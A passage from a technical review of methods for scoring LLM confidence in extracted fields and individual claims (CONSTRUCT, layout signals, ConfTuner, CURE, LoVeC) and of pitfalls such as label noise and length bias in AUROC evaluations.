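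Kumar works for Perfios, a financial software company, but doesn't mention a product that uses the engine.

### Asking a model to argue against each field

Further model calls can also review the finished output. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes CONSTRUCT, a method that needs neither labelled fields nor token probabilities. CONSTRUCT sends the original instructions, the document and the extracted data to a reviewing model five times in parallel, with a different task each time.

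| Call | Task | Contribution to a field's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | argue that the whole output may be wrong, then rate it | none |
| 2 | for each field, argue that its value may be wrong, then rate it from 0 to 100 | the rating divided by 100 |
| 3 | for each field, explain any doubts and choose one of five levels of certainty | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 |
| 4 | list every field that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not |
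| 5 | assess the evidence for each field and its weaknesses, then list the doubtful fields | 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not |

In call 2, the reviewer must give 50 or less to any value it can't verify. A field's final score is the average of the last four contributions. In one example, a company called Crestview sells "its stake in us" in a financial text. GPT-4.1-mini left the company field blank and gave "us" as a location. The blank company field scored (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05, the lowest possible value, and the location scored 0.19. The five fields that the model correctly left blank each scored 0.95, the highest possible value.

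Goh and Mueller found many errors in the reference values of existing benchmarks, such as a lease end date given as "five years", so they built four new ones covering financial news, personal information, insurance claims and data tables. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, extracted the data, and GPT-4.1-mini reviewed it.

CONSTRUCT consistently ranked fields better than a reviewer that scored all fields in one call or one that scored each field in a separate call. Goh and Mueller present the field-level AUROCs only in charts. They don't compare CONSTRUCT with token probability for single fields. They also don't compare it with the average of five ordinary reviews, which would show whether the varied tasks improve the ranking or whether making more calls is enough.

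Removing any one call lowered AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%. Removing call 5, in which the model gives evidence for each field as well as its weaknesses, caused the largest drop, so instructions other than arguing against the output are also useful. These figures seem to include scores for whole documents, because removing call 1 lowered AUROC by 4.4% even though that call contributes nothing to the field scores.

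CONSTRUCT makes five calls however many fields there are. That is far fewer than the 56 calls needed to review each field separately on the personal information benchmark. The insurance benchmark has only four main fields, so reviewing each one separately would take fewer calls than CONSTRUCT. Those four fields also contain several values each, so a low score for the "header" field, for example, doesn't show whether the claim number or the date is wrong.

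All the benchmark documents are plain text, so these results don't cover poor scans. A reviewer that sees only the OCR text can't detect a misread digit unless it conflicts with something else. On the invoice above, it could notice that the total doesn't match the net amount and tax, but it would have no such clue if the invoice number were smudged.

Goh and Mueller have published their code, but they work for Cleanlab and have a commercial interest in the result. Finance and insurance companies that work with Cleanlab use the method. Cleanlab's *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* promotes the company's product for scoring fields. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, announced that Handshake, a supplier of AI training data, had acquired Cleanlab, including its technology for evaluating language models.

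### Blank fields, wrong formats and values in the wrong place

A wrong format is often the easiest error to find because a program can check whether a value has the required type, but such checks miss most errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models whose output had the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

A wrongly blank field is harder to score with signals from the page because it has no extracted value to locate or inspect. CONSTRUCT can score blank fields, as in the Crestview example. But most of the 56 personal information fields should be blank in any given text, so AUROC on that benchmark may largely reflect how well the reviewer recognizes easy blanks.

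A model can also read a value correctly and put it in the wrong field. In an example from *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted 08/06/2020 as the issue date of a broadcasting document, with a stated confidence of 0.995. That was the print date in the footer, and the correct date was 07/21/2020. Image sharpness and OCR agreement can't catch this error because the wrong date is clearly legible.

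Jin and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC therefore added layout signals. Their system finds earlier documents with a similar text layout and checks whether the value is where that field usually appears. It combines this with legibility, arithmetic and format checks, and agreement with a second model. The misplaced date scored 0.083, while the correct date, which the second model had extracted, scored 0.943.

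Across three datasets and two models, the combined signals had AUROCs from 0.91 to nearly 1, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for stated confidence and repeated sampling. On DocILE, the bank could automatically approve 49% of fields while keeping errors among them to 10%, compared with at most 1.6% using stated confidence. The arithmetic and format checks added little, because most wrong values were plausible and well formed.

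The matching rule also affects these results. Jin and colleagues ignore the order of the numbers when comparing dates, so a date with the day and month swapped, such as 3/4/2020 for 4/3/2020, counts as correct. Their models extracted 52% to 54% of DocILE fields correctly, against 73% in Kumar's test. The AUROCs of the two systems aren't directly comparable because the models, fields and matching rules differ.

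### Errors in the same document

Several fields in a document can fail for the same reason. One blurred area may cover three amounts, and swapping the net and gross totals makes two fields wrong. Goh and Mueller's results allow a rough test of how often errors occur together. If errors were independent and every field had the same accuracy p, a document with n fields would be entirely correct with probability pⁿ. The table compares pⁿ with the actual share of entirely correct documents for GPT-5.

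| Benchmark | Fields | Accuracy per field | Documents entirely correct if errors were independent | Documents entirely correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Personal information | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 73% | 76% |

Errors clearly cluster in the personal information benchmark, but there is little sign of clustering in the others. The calculation may understate the clustering, because the true figures for independent errors would be somewhat lower if some fields are harder than others. Poor scans would probably cause more clustering than these clean texts.

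Scan sharpness could therefore raise pooled AUROC without showing which field is wrong. Neither Kumar nor Jin and colleagues report AUROC within documents. Kumar kept each document's fields together when tuning the engine, but doesn't say whether the final test used separate documents. If it didn't, the engine could have learned to recognize particular bad scans.

### New types of document

Kumar tested the invoice-trained engine on 828 fields from CORD, a collection of receipts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.858 without retraining. This is encouraging, but Kumar reports no token-probability baseline for receipts, so it's unclear how much of the engine's advantage over token probability carried over to them. The scores also needed recalibration, which reduced the ECE from 0.237 to 0.025. Kumar calls the test zero-shot, although the recalibration used labelled receipts.

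*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values, and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, marked where each one appeared on the page. A trained function then used signals from the smaller model to estimate whether the value was correct and, separately, whether the marked location was. The researchers, at the technology company Quantiphi, trained the function on about 75,000 fields from invoices and other business documents. They tested it on similar documents and on two types it was not trained on, notices about large shareholdings and registration filings by foreign agents. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a value is correct.

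| Signals | Familiar types | Shareholding notices | Foreign-agent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the location | 0.793 | 0.531 | 0.699 |
| Token probabilities and OCR agreement | 0.906 | 0.614 | 0.769 |
| Token probabilities, hidden states and image features | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.814 |
| All signals | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
| Untrained yes-or-no question about each value | 0.729 | 0.655 | 0.607 |

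The full combination was excellent on familiar documents but lost most of its usefulness on shareholding notices, where asking the original Qwen model whether each value was correct worked better than any of the trained functions. Adding hidden states and image features to the OCR signals helped slightly on the filings and not at all on the notices. For judging locations, these internal signals made the ranking worse on both unfamiliar document types, and OCR agreement carried over best.

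A linear probe trained on other documents detected wrong locations in the notices at about chance level (AUROC 0.493), whereas one trained on labelled notices reached 0.911. The hidden states still contained the information, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

Labels from the new document type sometimes help. Harikrishnan and colleagues continued training the function on about 120 labelled fields from each unfamiliar type. The location score improved on both, from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the filings. The value score rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the filings, and even 358 labelled fields didn't restore it.

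An operator who adds a new type of form should therefore set aside some labelled documents for testing as well as for training, to check whether the new labels have made the score better or worse. Forms with several similar fields, such as two dates or three names, need particular attention. In every test by Harikrishnan and colleagues, the value score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.13 lower for fields that shared a type with another field on the form.

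## Models that state a confidence for each claim

A model can also write a confidence after each claim as part of its answer, such as "born in 1958 (0.6)". This requires no hidden states, extra samples or separate reader, and it works with models that users can access only through text.

Without training, models often state poor confidence scores. On SALT, stated confidence ranked units worse than token probabilities did. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model tasks where it should have been unsure. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could use words, but in 80% when it had to pick a number. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to state better numbers.

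### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

Training needs a penalty that is lowest when the stated number equals the real chance of being right. The Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, has this property. The table compares the average Brier score with the average absolute difference for a claim that is true 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Squared penalty if true | Squared penalty if false | Average squared penalty | Average plain difference |
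|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model gets the lowest average squared penalty by stating the honest 0.7, whereas with the plain difference it does best by claiming certainty. In general, if a claim is true with probability q and the model states p, the average squared penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only if p equals q, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states the true probability. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

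Suppose half of a model's claims are true 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, it minimizes its average penalty by stating 0.7 for every claim, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank the claims. Stating 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second lowers the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.17. The penalty therefore rewards ranking as well as calibration, provided the model can learn to distinguish the groups during training.

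### ConfTuner and the probabilities of confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply this penalty to a model that answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100. Just before writing the number, the model has a probability for each of the 101 options. ConfTuner computes the squared error for every option and averages these errors using the probabilities as weights:

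loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gives 90 a probability of 0.6 and 50 a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.11 for a correct answer and 0.59 for a wrong one. Training on a wrong answer therefore shifts probability towards lower numbers. Each answer needs only a correct or incorrect label, not a target confidence. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

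ConfTuner trains a model to state its confidence in a whole answer rather than in each claim. Training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four GPUs. Across five sets of questions, it reduced the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.277 to 0.108 and raised its average AUROC from 0.592 to 0.674, although accuracy fell slightly on all five. A linear classifier applied to the original model's last hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.656, so training the model to state its confidence improved the ranking of answers only slightly more than adding a classifier did.

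### How CURE trains a model to score its claims

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) extends stated confidence to single claims with a system called CURE. The model first writes its reasoning, including how sure it is of each point and why. It then lists its claims separately, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. CURE withholds claims that score below a threshold, normally 0.8, and has the model write the final answer from the rest, with their scores shown.

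One of the examples that Liu and Wang used to teach the format concerns the Haymarket Riot of 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before has a confidence of 0.4, and the vaguer claim that they killed several has 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, only the vaguer claim would appear in the answer.

Liu and Wang train Llama 3.1 8B in four steps.

1. The model learns the format from about 3,000 examples. VeriScore, a program that checks claims against retrieved evidence, labels each claim in them. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then rewrites the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.
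2. Reinforcement learning rewards claims that answer the question, make sense on their own and match the reasoning.
3. The model answers each prompt four times, and Liu and Wang pick the answer with the worst Brier score. The larger model corrects its confidences without changing its claims. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the corrected version over the original.
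4. Further reinforcement learning rewards correct claims. Each correct claim earns 0.4 and each wrong one costs 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if its chance of being right exceeds 60%. The reward affects only the tokens of the claims, to avoid disturbing the confidences.

The second step deals with claims that nobody could check. When asked to continue the series hydrogen, lithium, boron, an early version of the model produced the claim that "the series" starts with the first three elements of the periodic table. A reader who hasn't seen the question can't tell which series this means. The claim is also false, since helium is the second element, yet the model gave it a confidence of 0.99.

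The third step uses the Brier score only to choose which answers to correct. Each claim's corrected confidence depends on its label, so if a certain kind of claim is right 70% of the time, the model is trained on some of these claims with confidences above 0.8 and others with confidences near 0. It is not guaranteed to learn to state 0.7 for them.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Liu and Wang also tried a more direct approach, adding a Brier term to the reward for correct claims. This change improved accuracy but hardly improved ranking. On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce errors, AUROC rose from 0.605 to at most 0.621, compared with 0.648 after the DPO step. About 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9.

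The reinforcement learning method GRPO generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. These answers make different claims, so differences in the Brier term mostly reflect how many claims are right. The term adds up 1 minus the squared error for each claim. An overconfident answer with eight of ten claims correct, all stated at 0.95, therefore gets 8.2, while a perfectly calibrated answer with five of ten correct, all stated at 0.5, gets 7.5. DPO avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same claims.

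Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar failure with whole answers. Training Qwen3-8B with a Brier reward lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The three models they examined initially stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of the answers were wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it produces. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model writes one number with probability 1 − ε, the total training signal on its choice of number is at most 2ε. A model that writes 0.95 98% of the time therefore receives a signal of at most 0.04, however bad that number is.

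Their remedy is to first train the model on examples that use the whole confidence scale evenly. The target for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. This initial training improved both calibration and ranking for five reinforcement learning methods.

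### What CURE improved

Liu and Wang compared CURE with the original Llama model and with LitCab, a method that learns a small adjustment to a model's token probabilities. For both baselines, the confidence in a claim comes from the probabilities of its tokens.

| Confidence score | FactBench: AUROC | FactBench: ECE | LongFact: AUROC | Biographies: AUROC | Biographies: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
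| Original model | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.591 | 0.691 | 0.124 |
| LitCab | 0.575 | 0.212 | 0.601 | 0.693 | 0.125 |
| CURE after step 1 | 0.563 | 0.137 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.361 |
| CURE after step 2 | 0.605 | 0.157 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.438 |
| CURE after step 3 | 0.648 | 0.159 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.195 |
| Full CURE | 0.667 | 0.136 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.189 |

CURE ranks claims best on FactBench and LongFact, but on biographies the original model's token probabilities are slightly better at ranking and much better calibrated. Liu and Wang suggest that the original model benefits there from giving uniformly low confidence to claims, most of which are wrong. That could explain its low ECE but not its AUROC, because uniform confidence can't rank claims. Each system writes its own answers and so scores different claims, which means small differences in AUROC tell us little. CURE did raise AUROC on biographies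 with another model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.513 to 0.672.

The gains in accuracy are larger. The main comparison is L2RF, a system that uses reinforcement learning to reward accurate, detailed and relevant answers.

| Share of claims correct | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2RF | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| CURE after step 2 | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| CURE after step 3 | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
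| Full CURE | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

On biographies, nearly all the improvement over L2RF comes with step 3, although that step trains the model to change only its confidences. The last step, which directly rewards correct claims, adds only 1.2 percentage points. Liu and Wang conclude that better calibration helps the model write more accurately. A simpler explanation is that better confidences let the threshold remove more wrong claims.

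VeriScore labels both the training and the test claims, so CURE may have learned some of VeriScore's mistakes, just as an uncertainty head can learn GPT-4o's.

### Fewer and safer claims

Withholding doubtful claims is useful, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model makes 20 claims per biography, 14 of them correct, and gives each a confidence of 0.9. After training, it makes only the 10 safest claims, 9 of them correct, still with a confidence of 0.9. Accuracy rises from 70% to 90% and ECE falls from 0.2 to zero, although the model is no better at scoring a claim and the reader gets five fewer correct facts.

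Making a claim vaguer has the same effect without reducing the number of claims, as with the "several" demonstrators in the Haymarket example. Calibration and accuracy therefore need to be considered alongside coverage, which is how much of the relevant information the answer contains.

Liu and Wang measured coverage on FactRBench, which lists reference facts for each question. They report that CURE covers about as much as the original model and offers a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage than the original model or L2RF. Raising the penalty per claim from 0.6 to 1.0 made the model too cautious and reduced coverage. However, they assessed the trade-off by comparing coverage on FactRBench with average accuracy on the other three benchmarks. They don't report coverage for biographies, where accuracy rose most and where withheld claims probably matter most.

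Having every method score the same text is a cleaner test of the confidences, because no method can gain by writing safer sentences. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, then had each method score the same sentences written by the original model. GPT-4o graded each sentence for accuracy using supplied evidence. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies.

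| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained stated confidence | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| Trained true-or-false question | 0.152 | 0.40 |
| Agreement among sampled answers (LUQ) | 0.200 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, supervised training only | 0.166 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.090 | 0.66 |

Training greatly improves the stated confidence scores even when the text is fixed. LoVeC ranks sentences about as well as sampling, and it ran 20 times faster in a test with Gemma 2 9B. Its lead in Brier score is less meaningful because Zhang and colleagues didn't rescale the sampling scores to match observed accuracy. Averaging the sampling and DPO scores raised the correlation to 0.73, so each contains information that the other lacks.

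LoVeC's GRPO version uses a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. On the test topics from the dataset used for training, it had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.087 for a squared penalty and 0.108 for the plain difference. The plain difference did worst, as expected from the arithmetic above, but its scores were still usable.

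When the LoVeC models wrote their own answers, the average length stayed between 131 and 134 words, and average accuracy rose only from 0.72 to 0.73 or 0.74. The models therefore probably didn't improve their scores mainly by writing less, though they could still have chosen vaguer statements. A LoVeC sentence can also contain several claims, so you can't always tell from a low confidence score which claim is wrong.

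### Stated confidence without training

Newer models may need less training to state useful confidence scores. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They compared four scores for each answer: the confidence stated with it, the model's reply to a later question about the probability that it is true (P(True)), its agreement with three more sampled answers, and the plain average of stated confidence and agreement.

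| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, so most of these differences are too small to trust. Agreement among samples did clearly worse, partly because all three samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. With three samples, the score also has only four possible values, which creates many ties. Averaging helped one model and hurt the other, but neither change was statistically reliable.

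For long answers, Meyer and colleagues tested only stated confidence. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. The researchers checked the 20 claims it marked as contradicted and overturned 15 of those judgments, which left 83 supported claims, five contradicted ones and 12 without enough evidence. The average confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.884.

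This is much higher than CURE's 0.676 on biographies, but the comparison is weak. There were only five false claims, so moving one of them in the ranking could change the AUROC by as much as 0.2. The prompt also asked for exactly five claims per person, which let the model choose facts it knew well. The false claims still had high confidence on average, and one was at 0.90 or above, so CURE's threshold of 0.8 would probably let several of them through.

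The stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the same trivia answers crossed the 0.8 threshold. Anyone who uses such a threshold therefore has to keep the prompt fixed or reset the threshold when the prompt changes.

### Whether the number follows the claim

The confidence stated for a claim may reflect how reliable the model is on the topic overall rather than how likely that claim is to be true. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole answers. Confidence stated before reasoning estimates whether the model will answer the question correctly, while confidence stated afterwards should estimate whether the answer it gave is right.

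To test how much the order matters, Li and colleagues had ConfTuner state its confidence before answering, so the number could depend only on the question. The average AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.674 when the answer came first. Most of ConfTuner's ability to rank answers therefore seems to come from recognizing hard questions. The answer mattered more for school mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.701 when the answer came first.

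All the claims in a biography share a topic, so a confidence score that depended only on the topic couldn't show which claims are wrong. Liu and Wang don't report within-response AUROC, so it's unclear how much of CURE's ranking depends on the topic.

LoVeC's results suggest that some of its confidence signal is shared across the sentences of an answer. In the fixed-text test on biographies, the GRPO version's confidence had a correlation with accuracy of 0.65 for sentences and 0.77 for whole answers. On test topics from the training dataset, hiding the confidences of earlier sentences lowered its sentence-level correlation from 0.57 to 0.43. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier confidences help the model focus on the current sentence. The model could also use them to estimate how reliable the answer has been so far, which would help because errors tend to cluster.

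*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced a model's wrong answers with other plausible wrong answers of the same kind, and the model's stated confidence fell. The paper concludes that stated confidence depends on which answer the model has committed to but is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. A drop in confidence after someone edits a claim is therefore not enough to show that the model has detected an error.

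### Confidence for each piece of evidence

A model's answer can be right even when some of its evidence is wrong. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) had models write their evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, with a confidence for each. For example, a model might correctly answer that Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award before Quentin Tarantino, but date Kurosawa's first award to 1980 instead of 1951. A low confidence for that triplet would reveal the error.

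The researchers tested models without extra training on 1,000 Japanese questions that require two or three facts. They compared the stated numbers with token probabilities and with how often each triplet appeared in ten samples. For GPT-4.1-mini, the ECE was 0.297 for the stated numbers, 0.172 for sampling and 0.095 for token probabilities. For the smaller Phi-4, it was 0.508 for the stated numbers and 0.107 for sampling.

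Ishii and colleagues looked for right answers with wrong evidence by taking the lowest sampling score among each answer's triplets. This gave AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.84 across three models, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the answer's own sampling score. A single confidence that the model stated for the whole chain of evidence gave 0.52 to 0.62, but this score did not come from sampling, so smaller units may not explain the whole difference.

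Ishii and colleagues also examined 90 wrong triplets that appeared in every sample. About half contained a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871, and 38% contained a name or entity confused with a similar one. In 10%, a detail was copied from the question, such as giving the azalea as a city's official flower because the question mentioned azaleas.

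## What a test of unit-level scores must rule out

A unit-level score can have a high AUROC because it separates right units from wrong ones, but also because of label errors, large differences in difficulty between prompts, or test data that closely resemble the training data. Label errors can also lower the AUROC of a good score. Researchers can check for most of these problems with data they already have.

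### Random errors in the labels

Suppose half the units in a test are right and half are wrong, and each label has the same probability r of being mistaken, whatever the unit's score. Let A be the score's true AUROC. AUROC compares a unit labelled right with a unit labelled wrong, and three cases are possible for each such pair.

| Labels in the pair | Probability | Chance that the unit labelled right scores higher |
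|---|---|---|
| both accurate | (1 − r)² | A |
| both mistaken | r² | 1 − A |
| one accurate, one mistaken | 2r(1 − r) | 0.5 |

In the last case both units are really right or both are really wrong, so the score can't do better than chance. Multiplying each probability by its chance and adding the results gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2r)(A − 0.5)

With 10% noise, a perfect score has a measured AUROC of 0.90. Scores with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 have measured AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.78, so the gap between them shrinks but their order stays the same. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*.

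Amit and colleagues express the result as an average shift of (e/N)|2A − 1|, where e is the number of mistaken labels and N the number of units. At 10% noise, this is 0.10 for a perfect score, 0.04 for a score with A = 0.70 and zero for guessing. In their worst case, an adversary chooses which labels to change, and the shift can reach 2e/N, or 0.20 at 10% noise. The shift can be just as large for a mediocre score, because such a score can still rank a few units very high or very low, and an adversary would change the labels of those units.

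Real tests seldom have equal numbers of right and wrong units. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a general result for errors that are independent of the score, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (w − v)(A − 0.5)

Here w is the share of true errors among the units labelled wrong, and v is the share among those labelled right. Label noise distorts the measurement far more when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 units are wrong and 10% of all labels are mistaken. The labeller marks 45 of the 50 wrong units and 95 of the 950 right ones as wrong, so w is 0.32. Five errors remain among the 860 units labelled right, so v is 0.006. A perfect score would then measure 0.66.

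### What the entity audit implies

The general formula can be used to check the AUROC of 0.90 that Obeso and colleagues report for their best probe on Llama-3.3-70B's long answers. They note that labelling errors put a ceiling on measured performance but don't calculate it. The estimates below are this report's own and use their label audit, in which Claude found 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unaltered entities.

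| Share of planted errors labelled wrong | Share of sound entities labelled wrong | Entities that are truly wrong | Measured AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 15.8% | 50% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 15.8% | 50% | 0.93 |
| 100% | 15.8% | 20% | 0.81 |

In the first row, 1,000 entities would include 500 errors, 403 of them labelled as wrong, and 500 correct entities, 79 of them labelled as wrong. Errors would then make up 0.84 of the entities labelled as wrong (w) and 0.19 of the rest (v). If label errors were independent, the ceiling would be 0.82, and the reported 0.90 would be impossible.

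However, the first row is too pessimistic, because Claude never selected the planted errors it missed, and the test covers only selected entities. The other two rows fit the test better. On these assumptions, even a perfect detector could reach 0.90 only if at least 40% of the entities were truly wrong, and the probe is unlikely to be perfect.

One explanation is that the audit overstates the noise in the test set. The audit used Wikipedia passages that a model had reworded, and the rewording may have introduced a few real errors that Claude correctly flagged, although Obeso and colleagues saw no sign of this. The other explanation is that the label errors are correlated with the probe's scores. Claude may flag true but obscure details, and the probe may score the same details highly.

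The existing human check found 84% agreement on 50 labels, which is too small a sample to settle the matter. A much better test would compute the probe's AUROC on several hundred entities that people have labeled carefully.

### Labels and scores with the same bias

Santilli and colleagues show how answer length causes correlated errors in confidence scores and correctness labels. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low confidence. ROUGE-L, a common automatic way to label answers as correct or wrong, measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference in the same order, and its usual version penalizes extra words. A long correct answer therefore tends to get both low confidence and a "wrong" label, which the test counts as a success for the score.

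One study tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, using four models and four sets of questions. The methods' ranking depended on how the answers were labelled. Scores based only on length were competitive when the labels were based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but they came last when a language model judged the answers. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the language models' labels agreed most closely with theirs.

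The effect can be large even when few labels are mistaken. Suppose a test has 500 long units and 500 short ones, and 20% of each group is wrong. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a score that only ranks short units above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labeller catches every error but also marks a quarter of the correct long units as wrong.

| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
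|---|---|---|
| Long units | 300 | 200 |
| Short units | 400 | 100 |

Only 10% of the labels are wrong, but the length score's measured AUROC is 0.62. It would have been 0.5 if the errors had been random.

Length can also be real evidence of an error. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label short answers to factual questions and found that wrong answers tended to be longer. For Mistral 7B, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for perplexity and 0.73 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, length had an AUROC of 0.67 and perplexity 0.78. Santilli and colleagues may have found less signal in length because they asked for one brief sentence, which leaves less room for answers to differ. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted refusals as errors, so length may partly have identified refusals.

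The source of the labels can make the same method look strong or weak. On one set of questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral with labels from ROUGE-L, but only 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. *The Illusion of Progress* calls this a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value. Relative to the higher value, the drop is 31%.

Researchers can also choose labels that favour their method, deliberately or not. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable labelling rule for each of 14 methods, the lowest token probability ranked among the top three methods in half of their tests. When they averaged over several judging models instead, it did so in an eighth. They recommend computing AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. The standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04 with one judge, and using four judges roughly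 halved it. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make, such as rejecting true details that are hard to find on the web.

Trained confidence functions are especially vulnerable to correlated errors because they can learn the labeller's mistakes. *Grounding Probes* acknowledges that its training and test data follow the same annotation convention, so good test results can't by themselves show that its probes detect unsupported text. Using a different labeller for the test data would make it harder to mistake a learned convention for accuracy.

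### Easy prompts and early positions

Even with perfect labels, a score can reach a high pooled AUROC just by tracking how hard each prompt is. Within-response AUROC removes this advantage, but a score can still benefit from simple patterns inside a response. Amit and colleagues found that units late in an answer are wrong more often. If accuracy fell steadily from 90% at the start of a long answer to 30% at the end, ranking the units by position alone would give a within-response AUROC of about 0.71. This is slightly above the range of 0.45 to 0.7 that they report for many models' confidence scores.

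A study needs baselines that use only a unit's position, its length or the topic of the prompt, fitted to the same labels and with the same type of classifier as the score under test. If a probe reaches 0.75 within responses and position alone reaches 0.71, most of the probe's apparent success could come from position.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) shows how strong a simple baseline can be. In one task, a model reads the description of a computer attack technique or software weakness and gives its code from a public catalogue. The response counts as wrong if it contains a code that doesn't exist. A classifier that used only the codes detected wrong responses from Qwen2.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.98, presumably because the model often invents the same codes. A probe could do about as well by recognizing the codes, without detecting any uncertainty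 in the model.

To measure what hidden states add, Li and colleagues first built a combined baseline from five sources:

- the identity of the answer, such as the code or the chosen letter
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token scores and agreement among repeated samples
- the text of the prompt

The baseline used a separate classifier for each source and another classifier to combine their outputs. Adding the output of a classifier trained on hidden states raised AUROC on the catalogue task by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions about computer security, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. When the Llama baseline also included the full response, its gain on these questions shrank from 0.060 to 0.039, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.026 to 0.052.

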